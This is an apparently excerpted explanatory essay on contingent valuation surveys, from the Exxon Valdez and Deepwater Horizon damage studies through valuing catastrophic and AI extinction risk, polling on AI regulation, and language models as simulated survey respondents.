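The *Exxon Valdez* spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil into Prince William Sound a few months before the ruling. The state of Alaska, which expected to sue Exxon, paid for a national survey. Carson, Mitchell and colleagues spent 18 months developing the questionnaire, with six focus groups and four pilot surveys (*Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use*, 2003).

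In 1991 interviewers visited a random sample of homes across the United States and completed 1,043 interviews, a response rate of 75%. Each interview took about 40 minutes, almost half of it spent explaining the spill and a programme to prevent another. For ten years, two Coast Guard ships would escort every tanker through the sound to help prevent accidents and contain any leaked oil. Oil companies would pay a special tax, and each household would pay a one-off federal tax of $10, $30, $60 or $120, depending on the version of the questionnaire.

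Where two designs seemed equally good, the researchers chose the one likely to give a lower value. They showed photographs of live birds but none of oiled ones, and told respondents that the spill had not threatened any Alaskan bird species with extinction. They also counted "not sure" as a vote against. Support was 67% when the cost was $10, and fell to 52% at $30, 51% at $60 and 34% at $120.

The researchers used a double-bounded question and combined both votes to estimate willingness to pay (WTP). Multiplying by roughly 91 million English-speaking households gives very different totals, depending on the statistic:

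| Statistic | WTP per household | National total |
|---|---|---|
| Median | $30 | $2.8 billion |
| Turnbull lower bound on the mean | $54 | $4.87 billion |
| Mean of a fitted curve that allows some people to value the programme at zero | $79 | $7.19 billion |

The original report for Alaska used the median and presented $2.8 billion as a lower bound. The higher totals depend much more on the respondents who would pay the most. About 9% of respondents would pay at least $250, and they account for $22 of the $54 Turnbull estimate.

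The answers were otherwise fairly orderly. People who thought the escort ships would not work offered less, people with higher incomes offered more, and only 3 of the 1,043 said yes to an amount above 2% of their income. Another survey organisation repeated the study two years later and got almost identical estimates, which is good evidence of reliability. But the survey did not ask separate groups about spills of different sizes, so it could not show whether people were valuing Prince William Sound or clean seas in general.

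### The settlement and the campaign against the method

Exxon settled with Alaska and the federal government for $1 billion in natural resource damages and restitution. It also spent over $2 billion on responding to the spill and restoring the area. Carson later wrote that the researchers had shared their results with Exxon and that the two sides then settled for about $3 billion. That figure is close to the survey's $2.8 billion, but money spent on responding to the spill did not count towards Exxon's liability. Both sides also faced legal uncertainty, including whether maritime law capped what Exxon owed. The settlement is therefore weak evidence about the survey's accuracy.

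Exxon's liability appears to have gone far beyond recreation. Hausman, Leonard and McFadden estimated the loss from cancelled recreation trips at only $4 million.

The Coast Guard soon introduced a programme much like the one in the survey. In 1992 a tanker with steering trouble came within about 100 feet of the rocks before its escort pushed it away. When the Coast Guard assessed the programme's benefits, it based the value of avoiding a spill on Exxon's settlement, which lawyers had negotiated.

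Exxon paid for a large body of research on contingent valuation, which Smith thought might be the biggest private evaluation of any economic method. The researchers presented their work at a conference in Washington in April 1992 and concluded that the method was unreliable. One speaker compared it to voodoo. According to an article in Choices (1993), a magazine about agricultural economics, Exxon and the American Petroleum Institute hired a consulting firm after the settlement, when the dispute was about the rules for future spills. Conversable Economist's *Contingent Valuation and the Deepwater Horizon Spill* (2018) cites a history by Harro Maas and Andrej Svorenčík of how Exxon organised the critics.

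Funding from Exxon or Alaska is a reason to read the research carefully. A more specific complaint is that the Exxon-funded criticism spread before other economists had checked it. Smith describes a *Harvard Law Review* article that based its critique entirely on the Exxon research. But the federal government never released the results of the studies it had sponsored for the case.

### The NOAA panel

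The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 required the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to write rules for damage claims. NOAA asked a panel of five economists and a survey researcher, led by the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, whether contingent valuation was reliable enough to use.

Arrow and colleagues assumed that passive-use losses are real. They took the critics' evidence seriously, especially the bird study, and concluded that surveys tend to overstate willingness to pay. But they held that the answers still contain useful information. They noted that firms use similar surveys to forecast demand for new products, and that courts accept imperfect estimates of other kinds of damage.

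Their solution was to make the survey as much like a real referendum as possible and to push every doubtful choice towards a lower value. The main rules were:

- interview a random sample, preferably face to face, because people can read a postal questionnaire before deciding whether to answer it;
- ask for a vote on a programme at a stated cost;
- measure WTP, not willingness to accept (WTA);
- remind respondents of their budgets and of undamaged places like the one in the survey;
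- let people decline to vote, and ask everyone to explain their answer;
- pass a scope test.

The panel put the burden of proof on the survey's designers. It would call the results unreliable if, for example, many people refused to take part or did not believe the questionnaire's account of recovery. A survey that met that burden could be "the starting point of a judicial process of damage assessment". Defendants could still argue that better reminders would have produced lower values, and a judge or jury would decide.

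Like the Turnbull bound, these cautious rules suit a court better than a regulator. If the wetland is worth $80 million and costs $50 million to protect, a government relying on a cautious estimate of $45 million would let the developers drain it.

The panel also proposed an unusual way around people's difficulty with dollar amounts. The government would first produce careful damage estimates for a few reference spills, small and large. After a new spill, researchers would ask people whether they would pay more or less to prevent it than to prevent one of the reference spills. Market researchers had found that surveys measure relative demand better than absolute demand. The idea is also supported by the later finding that people agree more about the ranking of public problems than about dollar amounts. But any error in the reference values would carry over to every later case.

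In *Was the NOAA Panel Correct about Contingent Valuation?* (1996), Carson, Hanemann and colleagues reported the first survey to follow the guidelines and include a scope test. The survey concerned pollution off southern California by the pesticide DDT and industrial chemicals called PCBs. One group of respondents voted on a plan to speed up the recovery of two bird and two fish species by 45 years, and another group voted on a plan to speed up the recovery of only the two fish species by 10 years. Respondents valued the larger plan almost twice as much as the smaller one, so the survey passed the scope test.

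Johnston, Boyle and colleagues relaxed several of the panel's rules in their 2017 guidance, which also covers choice experiments. They accept postal and internet surveys where researchers can justify them. They recommend choosing between WTP and WTA case by case, partly according to who holds the rights to the resource, instead of always favouring WTP because it is lower. Above all, they pay more attention to whether respondents believe their answers will have consequences, which economists had hardly studied in 1993.

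### *Deepwater Horizon*

The 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* spill in the Gulf of Mexico led to another national survey. Richard Bishop, Kevin Boyle and colleagues published the results in *Science* in 2017. Respondents voted on whether to pay a one-off tax for a programme that would prevent a similar spill over the next 15 years. Half read about injuries including oiled marshes, dead birds and lost recreation trips. The other half also read about harm to dolphins, deep-water corals and other animals.

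Average willingness to pay (WTP) was at least $136 per household for the smaller set and $153 for the larger one. Multiplying $153 by about 113 million households gives $17.2 billion. As expected, households would pay more for the larger set, but it is hard to say whether the $17 difference is large enough, because dead birds and damaged coral can't be measured in a common unit.

BP had already settled in 2016 for about $20.8 billion, including up to $8.8 billion for natural resource damages. The government trustees based their plan mainly on the restoration the Gulf needed, as the Ohio court had preferred. The survey may have strengthened their position in the negotiations, but the settlement did not adopt its figure. The parties in both of the largest US oil-spill cases settled before a judge had to decide how much weight to give a national survey as evidence.

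### Is some number better than no number?

The *Deepwater Horizon* spill revived the academic dispute over contingent valuation, and in 2012 the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* published three articles on the dispute. Hausman argued that surveys still overstated values, produced a large gap between willingness to pay and willingness to accept, and failed adding-up tests. He predicted that people would pay about as much to protect Prince William Sound as to protect both it and an imaginary "Prince Andrew Sound". He thought officials should give such surveys no weight, and that "no number" was still better than a number from contingent valuation.

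Carson replied that leaving out passive-use value usually means treating it as zero, which is almost certainly wrong. He also pointed out that most of these surveys inform cost-benefit analysis, not lawsuits. For example, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had used contingent valuation to estimate the benefits of the Clean Water Act, which are largely recreation and passive use. Kling, Phaneuf and Zhao (2012), in *From Exxon to BP*, took a middle position. They reviewed two decades of theory and experiments and offered criteria so that readers could judge validity themselves. Haab and colleagues (2013), in *From Hopeless to Curious?*, answered Hausman's claims and thought it was too early to dismiss the method, but did not say that the dispute was over.

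Hausman's case depends partly on what would replace the survey. One of his suggestions is habitat equivalency analysis, in which trustees work out how much habitat a polluter must restore or create to make up for the damage. Carson accepts that this may work for a small injury if the replacement is nearby and similar. But he gives the extreme example of destroying all the wetlands in San Francisco Bay and restoring prairie in Nebraska instead. Ecologists can count hectares and species in both places, but cannot tell from those counts how much prairie would leave the public as well off as before.

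Hausman would otherwise rely on expert agencies and Congress, a position the OECD calls controversial. Experts know more than most survey respondents about oil, birds and the cost of escort ships. Arrow and colleagues noted that this knowledge concerns how to provide a public good and what it costs, and they proposed checking survey values against those of an expert panel. Lusk (2012), in *How Reliable Are Surveys of Public Opinion and Preference*, objects that experts choose their fields because they think them important, so their values are unlikely to match the public's. A marine biologist may care more about the sound than the average taxpayer does, and an expert on oil transport may care less.

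Legislators answer to voters, but they hear more from some than from others. Ascher and Steelman (2006) quote the economist John Loomis, who argues that without valuation studies only people with a large stake in a decision will be heard. For example, developers who want to drain a wetland will attend the hearing, but a million households that would each pay $80 to save it probably won't. Ascher and Steelman also warn that valuation by experts can crowd out more active forms of public participation, so a survey is a poor substitute for a hearing.

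Hausman and Peter Diamond argued in 1994 that Congress will decide with or without a survey, so the relevant comparison is between its decisions in each case. On that view, a survey is useful if it makes bad decisions less likely, which depends on how large its error could be compared with the gap between benefits and costs.

The survey estimates the wetland's benefit at $80 million, and the cost is $50 million. Dividing the benefit by 2.1, the average overstatement in one of the larger meta-analyses, reduces it to $38 million and reverses the decision, so that survey should not settle the matter. The *Exxon Valdez* total of $2.8 billion is more robust. Even a third of it is more than 200 times the estimated loss from cancelled recreation trips, so a claim based on recreation alone would almost certainly have been too low. This reasoning fails only if respondents would have offered similar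 amounts for any stretch of coast, which Hausman believes they would.

### Whose values count

The number of households counted can matter more than errors in WTP per household, which economists have argued about for decades. Suppose the million households in the region around the wetland would pay an average of $80 each, or $80 million in total. If the government also counts 20 million households elsewhere that would pay an average of $5 each, it adds $100 million and more than doubles the total.

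In a lawsuit, the law may determine whose losses count. Trustees sue on behalf of a defined group, and people outside it may suffer losses that nobody can claim for. Arrow and colleagues give the example of the *Nestucca* oil spill, where researchers surveyed only Washington State and British Columbia. The researchers may have assumed that people further away cared too little to justify the cost of surveying them, or the two governments that sponsored the study may have defined the relevant public as their own residents.

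Researchers also have to decide what to assume about people who did not respond. The *Exxon Valdez* team gave extra weight to respondents from under-represented groups, such as single people and the elderly. That corrects for differences in age or household type, but not for a lack of interest in the survey. If the quarter who did not take part would have paid nothing, the Turnbull total would fall from $4.87 billion to about $3.7 billion. People did not learn the topic until the interview was under way, which makes such a large bias less likely than in a postal survey, where people can see the topic before deciding whether to reply.

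A third problem arises when governments add up values across programmes as well as across people. Arrow and colleagues doubted that an average household would pay even $5 per case to prevent every possible case of environmental damage. At that rate, a thousand such programmes would cost the household $5,000.

### Moving a value from one place to another

A good survey takes months or years, so agencies often borrow a value from an earlier study, a practice called benefit transfer. The simplest version uses the same figure at the new site. If households near one wetland would pay $80, the analyst assumes that households near another would too. A function transfer adjusts the figure for differences between the sites. Suppose willingness to pay is proportional to the square root of income, and incomes at the new site are half as high. The transferred value is then $80 × √0.5, or about $57.

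To test the practice, researchers carry out surveys at both sites and compare the transferred value with the local one:

transfer error = |transferred value − local value| ÷ local value

In a 2013 meta-analysis of 1,071 transfer errors from 31 studies, Kaul, Boyle and colleagues found a median error of 39% and a mean of 172%. With an error of 39%, a transferred value of $80 could correspond to a local value of about $58 or $131. Function transfers tended to have smaller errors than simple ones, as did transfers that combined several studies.

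The mean error is so much higher than the median because a few transfers have very large errors, and an analyst who has no local survey can't tell whether hers is one of them. Transfer errors also measure only the difference between two survey estimates, so the error can be zero even if both surveys overstate willingness to pay by half.

### Regulators and national accounts

US agencies often have to compare the benefits of major rules with their costs. The White House guidance for these comparisons, Circular A-4, dates from 2003. It allows agencies to use both revealed and stated preferences but favours revealed ones, other things being equal. A 2023 revision allowed agencies to give more weight to benefits for poorer people, which would have reduced the advantage that measuring benefits by willingness to pay gives to the rich. In January 2025 President Trump ordered officials to withdraw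 the revision and restore the 2003 version.

A year later, in its analysis of a rule on new gas turbines, the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. It said its earlier figures had implied more certainty than the science supported. Those figures relied heavily on the value of a statistical life (VSL), which rests on wage data as well as surveys, so an agency may drop an estimate even when part of the evidence comes from markets. Livermore (2026), in *What We Lose When a Species Disappears*, warns that values nobody can express in the terms of welfare economics tend to lose in regulatory decisions. Leaving out the dollar figure for health is likely to have a similar effect, because the costs of such rules still appear in dollars and readers can subtract costs from benefits only if both are in the same unit.

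National statisticians want figures for nature that they can compare with gross domestic product (GDP), which values goods at their price and excludes anything more that buyers would have paid. They therefore use exchange values, the amounts for which people trade a service or could trade it. Suppose 2,000 anglers a year would visit the wetland at an entry price of $20, but would have paid up to $50 on average. The exchange value is $40,000, while a cost-benefit analysis would count $100,000. The exchange value also excludes whatever taxpayers who never visit would pay to save the wetland.

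Australia published its first national ecosystem accounts in 2025. *Valuing nature's contribution* (2026), from the Australian Bureau of Statistics, gives some of the estimates in Australian dollars. The bureau valued wild fish caught in 2021–22 at $463 million, based on data about fishing quotas and licences, and surface water in 2022–23 at $864 million, based on prices in water markets. It valued the role of forests, grasslands and other ecosystems in regulating the global climate at $218 billion, in an economy of $2.3 trillion. The climate estimate comes from a "carbon rental" technique and is much further from an observed sale than the other two, yet it is more than 160 times their sum. The bureau calls the valuation of ecosystem services experimental and contestable.

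The international framework behind these accounts ranks methods by how close they are to market prices. The Ohio court rejected a similar ranking for damage claims. Both choices are reasonable, because accounts have to be consistent with GDP, whereas damages are supposed to compensate people for what they have lost, including things that no one could have sold them. A damage claim for a forest based on its value in the national accounts would leave out most of what the public cared about. Nor does the *Exxon Valdez* total belong in GDP, since it measures what people would give up rather than what they actually spent.

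## Valuing future and catastrophic risks

The *Exxon Valdez* survey described an accident that had already happened. People asked about a war or a pandemic in the next century have no such event to picture, and few of their purchases reveal how much they value preventing it. Economists usually start from values for small, familiar risks and scale them up. The resulting figures are very large, and their accuracy depends on how people respond to probability, delay and the number of deaths.

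### Paying for a small change in risk

Suppose someone would pay $500 to cut her risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. She should pay almost exactly $1,000 for a cut of 2 in 10,000, because the first $500 hardly changes what she can afford and the first cut hardly changes her chance of survival. This makes the scope test much stricter for small risks than for birds or wetlands, where each extra unit may matter less. If she would pay only $550 for the larger cut, her value of a statistical life (VSL) is $5 million or $2.75 million, depending on which cut the researcher asked about.

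Surveys rarely find anything close to this proportionality. In 1999, James Hammitt and John Graham reviewed 25 contingent valuation studies of mortality risk. According to *Cognitive Ability and Scale Bias in the Contingent Valuation Method*, willingness to pay (WTP) rose with the size of the risk cut in most of them, but the rise was not near-proportional in any. *Valuing non-marginal changes in mortality and morbidity risk* (Herrera-Araujo, Rheinberger and Hammitt, 2022) cites a later analysis of 405 studies, fewer than 20% of which showed any sensitivity to the size of the cut. The two counts may differ partly because a study that offers everyone the same cut cannot show whether WTP changes with its size.

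Hammitt and Graham also ran their own survey about car airbags. A paper in EPA's *Valuing Health for Environmental Policy with Special Emphasis on Children's Health Issues* (1999) reports that doubling the risk reduction raised WTP by only 23%. When the initial risks were larger, a 50% larger reduction raised WTP by only 6%. Many respondents had trouble with the numbers, and 32% did not know that 5 in 100,000 is less than 1 in 10,000.

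Pictures seem to help. Corso, Hammitt and Graham (2001) asked people about a side-impact airbag that would reduce their annual risk of dying in a crash to 1.5 in 10,000, from either 2.0 or 2.5. The second cut is twice as large as the first. Some respondents saw the risks on a scale, some saw a sheet of 25,000 dots, and some saw no picture. Preliminary results from 1,104 interviews, which the researchers presented at the EPA workshop, were:

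| Visual aid | WTP for the larger cut ÷ WTP for the smaller cut |
|---|---|
| None | 1.10 |
| Linear scale | 1.37 |
| Logarithmic scale | 1.65 |
| 25,000 dots | 1.92 |
| *Proportional response* | *2.00* |

In the published analysis, answers were consistent with proportionality for the dots and the logarithmic scale but not for the linear scale. But the estimates are imprecise. With about 275 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the dots runs from about 1.3 to 2.9. Dots did not work in a survey about cardiac arrest outside hospital, where people who saw them offered less for the larger risk reduction than for the smaller one.

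### Why small-risk values cannot simply be scaled up

Herrera-Araujo and colleagues suggest asking people what they would pay to cut a risk, such as their lifetime risk of cancer, by whole percentage points. People understand a risk of 1 in 100 better than one of 1 in 1,000, and remember it better three weeks later. But the value of a statistical life (VSL) is the rate at which people trade money for very small changes in risk, so dividing willingness to pay by a large risk reduction gives the wrong VSL.

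Income limits how much a person will pay for safety. As she pays more, she has less left for everything else, and each further dollar is harder to give up. Her willingness to pay also depends on the dead-anyway effect, which Zeckhauser and Viscusi illustrate with Russian roulette. A player should pay more to remove one bullet when the gun holds five than when it holds two, because with four or five bullets she is unlikely to live to spend her money.

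Suppose a woman has $2 million to spend over the rest of her life, including future earnings. Her well-being is 6 − 2,000,000/w if she lives with w dollars to spend, and zero if she dies. For very small risks her VSL is $10 million. The most she would pay, C, to remove a risk r of immediate death satisfies:

6 − 2,000,000/(2,000,000 − C) = 5 × (1 − r)

| Risk removed | $10 million × risk | What she would pay |
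|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 1 in 100 | $100,000 | $95,000 |
| 1 in 10 | $1 million | $667,000 |
| 1 in 2 | $5 million | $1.43 million |

Multiplication works fairly well for a 1% risk if she can borrow against everything she will ever earn. If she has to pay out of this year's income, it fails at much smaller risks. Her valuation also depends on who has the right to decide. She would pay $667,000 to remove a 10% risk, but would need $2.5 million to accept one, and no sum would persuade her to accept a risk above 1 in 6. A government that measures only willingness to pay could therefore greatly understate the harm of imposing a large risk on people who are now safe.

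Herrera-Araujo and colleagues developed a statistical correction for both effects that recovers the small-risk value from answers about large risks. It worked well on simulated respondents. Real respondents may not follow the model that generated the simulated answers, so the correction still needs to be tested on people.

Another approach is to ask people directly about large sacrifices, without using probabilities. *For Shorter or Poorer* (Decerf, Sterck and Hoy, 2025) reports a survey of 20,000 people in seven countries about a drug that would lengthen their lives. In one version, paying for the drug would leave their household in permanent poverty, and in another it would halve their household's income. The average and median answers implied that people would spend no more than about two years in poverty to gain one year of life. This puts a limit on how much a population would give up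 even for a guaranteed benefit, which no multiple of the VSL can do.

### From $100,000 a head to a budget for AI safety

The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts with the simple multiplication. US agencies value preventing a death at about $10 million. If advanced AI carries a 1% risk of killing everyone, removing that risk would be worth:

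0.01 × $10 million = $100,000 per person

The figure exceeds annual US output, which is about $85,000 per person. Jones points out that it reflects the value of people's whole remaining lives, and that they could pay it over many years. Spread over one or two decades, it comes to 5% to 10% of income a year. This still assumes that money can remove the entire risk.

His model drops that assumption. A typical person has income y and spends x of it on reducing the risk during a period of, say, ten years. At the end of the period, AI causes human extinction with probability δ(x). She chooses x to maximise:

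u(y − x) + [1 − δ(x)] × βV

Here u is her well-being from what she consumes during the period, V is her well-being from the rest of her life if she survives, and β discounts V because it comes later. She should keep spending until the last dollar costs her as much well-being now as it is expected to save later:

u′(y − x) = −δ′(x) × βV

The left side rises as she gives up more consumption, which the simple multiplication ignores. The right side falls as she spends more, because Jones assumes that the cheapest ways to reduce the risk come first:

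δ(x) = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × exp(−kx)]

δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that spending could remove, and k is how quickly the removable risk falls as spending rises. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1%, φ is one half, and spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk.

A rough calculation starts with a 40-year-old who survives the ten years and has about 30 years left, worth roughly 120 times annual consumption after discounting. Half of a 1% risk of losing those years is worth 0.6 of a year's income. Subtracting 0.2 because spending is only partly effective leaves 0.4, or 40% of income a year. The approximation is inaccurate when people give up that much, and the exact answer is 15.8%, which would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

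| Change to the baseline | Best share of GDP to spend each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Value of life is $5 million instead of $10 million | 8.3% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| Some weight on future generations | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn from wide ranges. The best share to spend averaged 8.1%, but it was zero in a third of the runs, mostly because the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it. Economists have a long, though disputed, record of data on the value of life, but no comparable evidence on how much a given budget would reduce the risk from AI. The best share is very sensitive to the size of that reduction.

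The baseline counts only the survival of people now alive, as each values her own life. It leaves out future generations, and it may also understate what people alive today would pay to prevent extinction. A VSL estimated from wages reflects a worker's risk of a death that her family would survive, leaving them to inherit her savings. Extinction would also kill her children and leave nobody to inherit those savings, so she should be willing to pay more to avoid it.

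Other economic models also give very high values. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a planner who maximises society's well-being would give up 70% or more of yearly consumption to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. Like Jones's figures, this comes from a model rather than a survey, so it is what people should pay if the model describes their preferences correctly.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply ordinary cost-benefit analysis to nuclear war, pandemics and AI. They start from published estimates that together imply at least a 17% chance over a century of a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people or more. If the risk is constant, that is about 1.85% per decade, and an average American's risk of dying in such a catastrophe is about 1% per decade. They conclude that governments should spend much more on prevention, even if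 future generations are given no weight. But because no such catastrophe has happened, the risk estimates are based on judgement, not observed frequencies.

### How much the distant future is worth today

Jones discounts future well-being by 1% a year. The choice of rate matters little for a benefit ten years away, but over a century it can matter more than everything else in the calculation. A benefit worth $1 million in 100 years is worth $77,000 today at a discount rate of 2.6% a year and $7,600 at 5%.

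Few markets reveal how people value the distant future, because hardly any bonds last more than a few decades. Giglio, Maggiori and Stroebel (2015) found an exception in British and Singaporean housing. A freehold lasts for ever, while a leasehold lasts for a fixed term, often 99 or 999 years, after which the home returns to the freeholder. The difference in price between a 100-year leasehold and an otherwise identical freehold is therefore what buyers pay today for the use of the home after the first 100 years.

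If r is the annual discount rate and rents grow at rate g, that difference as a share of the freehold price is:

exp(−(r − g) × 100)

If the discount rate exceeded rent growth by 5 percentage points, the value of using the home after year 100 would make up only 0.7% of the freehold price, so a 100-year leasehold would sell for almost as much as a freehold. Using hedonic regressions, the researchers found that 100-year leaseholds sold for more than 10% less than freeholds. They concluded that households discount benefits a century away at less than 2.6% a year.

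Buyers spent real money, but on an asset they could sell or leave to their heirs. Someone who pays extra for a freehold may care nothing about who lives there in 2125, as long as the next buyer will pay extra too. The discount rate implied by these prices may also be wrong for preventing disasters. Rents tend to fall in bad times, so investors want a higher return for holding property. A flood defence is most useful in bad times, which is a reason to discount its benefits at a lower rate.

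Surveys can ask about delayed benefits directly, at least within a respondent's own lifetime. Many environmental policies need such values. In an analysis reported by the EPA workshop, three-quarters of the deaths that cleaner air prevented in 1990 were among people aged 65 or over, so a 40-year-old who pays for cleaner air now is mostly buying safety for her old age. Her WTP today for a small risk cut at a later age should be:

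risk cut × VSL at that age × chance of living that long × discount factor

Suppose a 40-year-old woman has a 95% chance of reaching 60, her value of a statistical life (VSL) at that age will be $10 million, and she discounts at 3% a year. Reducing her risk of death at 60 by 1 in 10,000 is then worth about $526 to her now. The same reduction would be worth $1,000 if it were immediate and her VSL were already $10 million.

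People differ in when they want a reduction in their risk of death. Hammitt and Tunçel (2023), in *Monetary values of increasing life expectancy*, offered about 1,000 Americans three ways to gain the same few days or weeks of life expectancy. One reduced their risk of death only in the next decade, one reduced it by the same amount in every decade, and one reduced it by the same percentage in every decade, which helps most in old age. The three were ranked consistently by 88% of respondents, but 12% always preferred the earlier benefits and 20% always preferred the later ones. Willingness to pay rose with the number of days gained and averaged about $500,000 per year of life. Because preferences about timing vary this much, a single discount rate will misrepresent many people's preferences, even for benefits they receive themselves.

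No survey can include people who have not been born. If a flood in 2150 would ruin a million households, a survey today can measure only how much people alive now care about those households, which may be far less than the households' own loss. People alive now also decide what to assume about the victims' wealth and tastes. An economist can add a value for future people, as Jones does when he counts a future population as large as today's, but the economist assumes this value rather than inferring it from people's choices.

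Extinction raises a further problem, because the future people would never exist and so could not suffer a loss. Some philosophers still think that preventing many happy lives would be an enormous loss. Shulman and Thornley argue that a democratic government can't base its policy on that view, because most people reject its implications, including extreme sacrifices now for tiny reductions in risk. They think governments should spend only as much as present people are willing to pay on projects that mainly benefit the distant future, such as refuges from which civilisation could recover.

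### Many deaths at once and the end of humanity

Standard cost-benefit analysis counts expected deaths, so a programme that prevents one certain death has the same value as one that removes a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident killing 1,000 people. For a catastrophe, it matters whether people count deaths this way, and whether they think everyone dying is worse than the number of deaths alone would suggest.

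Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested the second point with a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Someone who counts deaths should choose the first difference, since it involves four times as many. Someone who thinks mainly of humanity's lost future should choose the second, because humanity could recover from the loss of 80%.

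Only 23% of the British participants and 19% of the Americans judged extinction uniquely bad in this sense. Small changes to the description had large effects:

| Version | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% |
| Catastrophe makes people unable to have children instead of killing them | 47% | 29% |
| Catastrophe kills zebras instead of humans | 44% | 35% |
| Reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
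| Survivors' descendants enjoy a very long and very good future | 77% | 67% |

(The American result for the second version did not differ significantly from the original.)

Schubert and colleagues think that people first picture the victims and neglect the long term until something draws their attention to it. In a separate piece about the study, *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert (2019) concludes that people's views on extinction may be relatively unstable. A WTP survey about extinction would face the same difficulty, because the researcher has to either mention the future or leave it out, and either choice may change the answers. The reminder in this study was true and relevant, so the answers given without it are not obviously a better measure of what people care about.

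People also seem to respond weakly to the number of deaths. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority. The median answer was 20%. When participants first answered the same question about the death of everyone in a city of one million, the median for extinction fell to 9.5%. Even that threshold is high, since a 9.5% chance of losing all 8 billion people means 760 million expected deaths.

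The lower bar did not lead participants to give extinction more priority over health care, education or other issues. Neither did a 10 to 15 minute lesson in multiplying probabilities by consequences in another experiment. This may be because people base their priorities on something other than expected deaths, such as a duty to help people who are suffering now. It may also be because they doubt the money would achieve much, which would be a good reason in Jones's model.

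### Questions with a price and questions without one

Coleman and colleagues found in one survey that 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society. When other Americans ranked reducing this risk against seven other issues, it came sixth, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The first question let people support reducing extinction risk without giving up another cause.

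Respondents also thought the world should spend far more on the problem. The median answer was 11% of global income, compared with the 2% they thought it spends now. The 11% is close to the 8.1% average in Jones's simulations, but this means little because nobody told respondents what 11% would cost their own household, and they probably had no idea how large a sum it was.

*Climate change, large risks, small risks, and the value per statistical life* describes a contingent valuation study in Spain and the United Kingdom of programmes that warn people about extreme heat and help those at risk. Spanish respondents saw a cost of €10, €20, €50 or €100, and British respondents saw similar amounts in pounds. Willingness to pay was about €50 a year for ten years in both countries. Because the survey stated a cost, it produced an amount that a government can compare with the programme's cost per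 person, which would not be possible with a finding that most people support heat warnings.

But a price does not eliminate insensitivity to the size of a risk. The VSL implied by the answers ranged from €1.1 million to €4.7 million, depending on the size of the risk cut. It would have been constant if WTP had been proportional to the cut. The researchers also did not present the question as a referendum, because people in both countries associate referendums with constitutional questions such as Catalan independence and Brexit. This made the survey more realistic but removed some of the incentive to answer truthfully that a binding vote provides.

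Recent surveys about AI regulation mostly leave out its cost. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, an American research and polling group, surveyed 1,007 likely voters. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), says that 78% preferred mandatory safety standards, while 8% preferred no regulation, and that 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight questions, which differed in both substance and wording.

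Support for banning local data centres depended heavily on the alternative. When the alternative was allowing them with no AI rules, 57% of voters chose the ban. When it was allowing them with safety rules, 38% did. This shift can be consistent, because a voter who likes regulated data centres best and unregulated ones least would choose the ban only in the first question. Reporting that "57% support a ban" is therefore misleading unless the alternative is also given.

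*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment, which is similar to a choice experiment but in this case had no cost attribute. In December 2025, 14,239 people in seven countries chose between pairs of proposals for regulating AI. The proposals differed in whether they put innovation or safety first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Putting safety first made people 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal. Government control and international rules each had about a quarter of that effect.

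If the three effects simply add up, these results imply that most people would choose a safety-first proposal run nationally by companies over an innovation-first one run internationally by governments, because the 12-point effect of safety is larger than the other two effects combined (3 + 3). But the 12 points can't be converted into WTP without a weight on cost, which these results don't include. The 12 points are also an average, and the preference for safety was not statistically significant in China.

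When a survey question states no cost, a yes shows at best that the respondent's WTP is above zero. Suppose 80% of people in each of two countries support mandatory testing of AI systems, but each supporter would pay $5 a year for it in one country and $500 in the other. A poll that stated no cost would give the same result in both. If respondents guess at the cost, or assume that technology companies will bear it, even a no is hard to interpret, because they may be rejecting a price that only they had in mind. In the *Exxon Valdez* survey, whether a majority supported the escort ships depended on the cost respondents were given.

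Questions about AI regulation would need to describe carefully what people would give up, because much of it may not be a tax. Safety testing could delay a new medicine or keep the price of a service higher for longer. A choice experiment could vary these losses, a household payment and the size of the risk reduction, and show the probabilities with dots or a similar aid. Researchers could then see how quickly support falls as the losses and payment grow, and whether people would give up more for a larger reduction in risk.

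## Language models as simulated respondents

The *Exxon Valdez* team spent 18 months developing its questionnaire before interviewing 1,043 people. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can answer the same questions thousands of times in a few hours. Some researchers propose simulating respondents with these models. They give a model a profile, such as a 58-year-old teacher in Ohio who earns $60,000, and ask whether that person would vote for the wetland programme at a cost of $80. They repeat this with other profiles and costs, then estimate willingness to pay (WTP) as if people had answered. Models may have learned how people make trade-offs from the vast amounts of text they are trained on, much of it about what people want and regret. In tests they often get the direction of people's preferences right, but the amounts are much less dependable.

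### Building a simulated respondent

The simplest profiles contain only demographic facts, which reveal little about any one person. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes 14,000 simulated respondents, each built from the profile of one participant in the European Social Survey. The participants' real answers to 15 attitude questions varied along nearly ten independent dimensions, but the simulated answers varied along about five because the model relied on a few cues in each profile. This is a serious problem for valuation, since a few people with unusually strong feelings can account for much of mean WTP.

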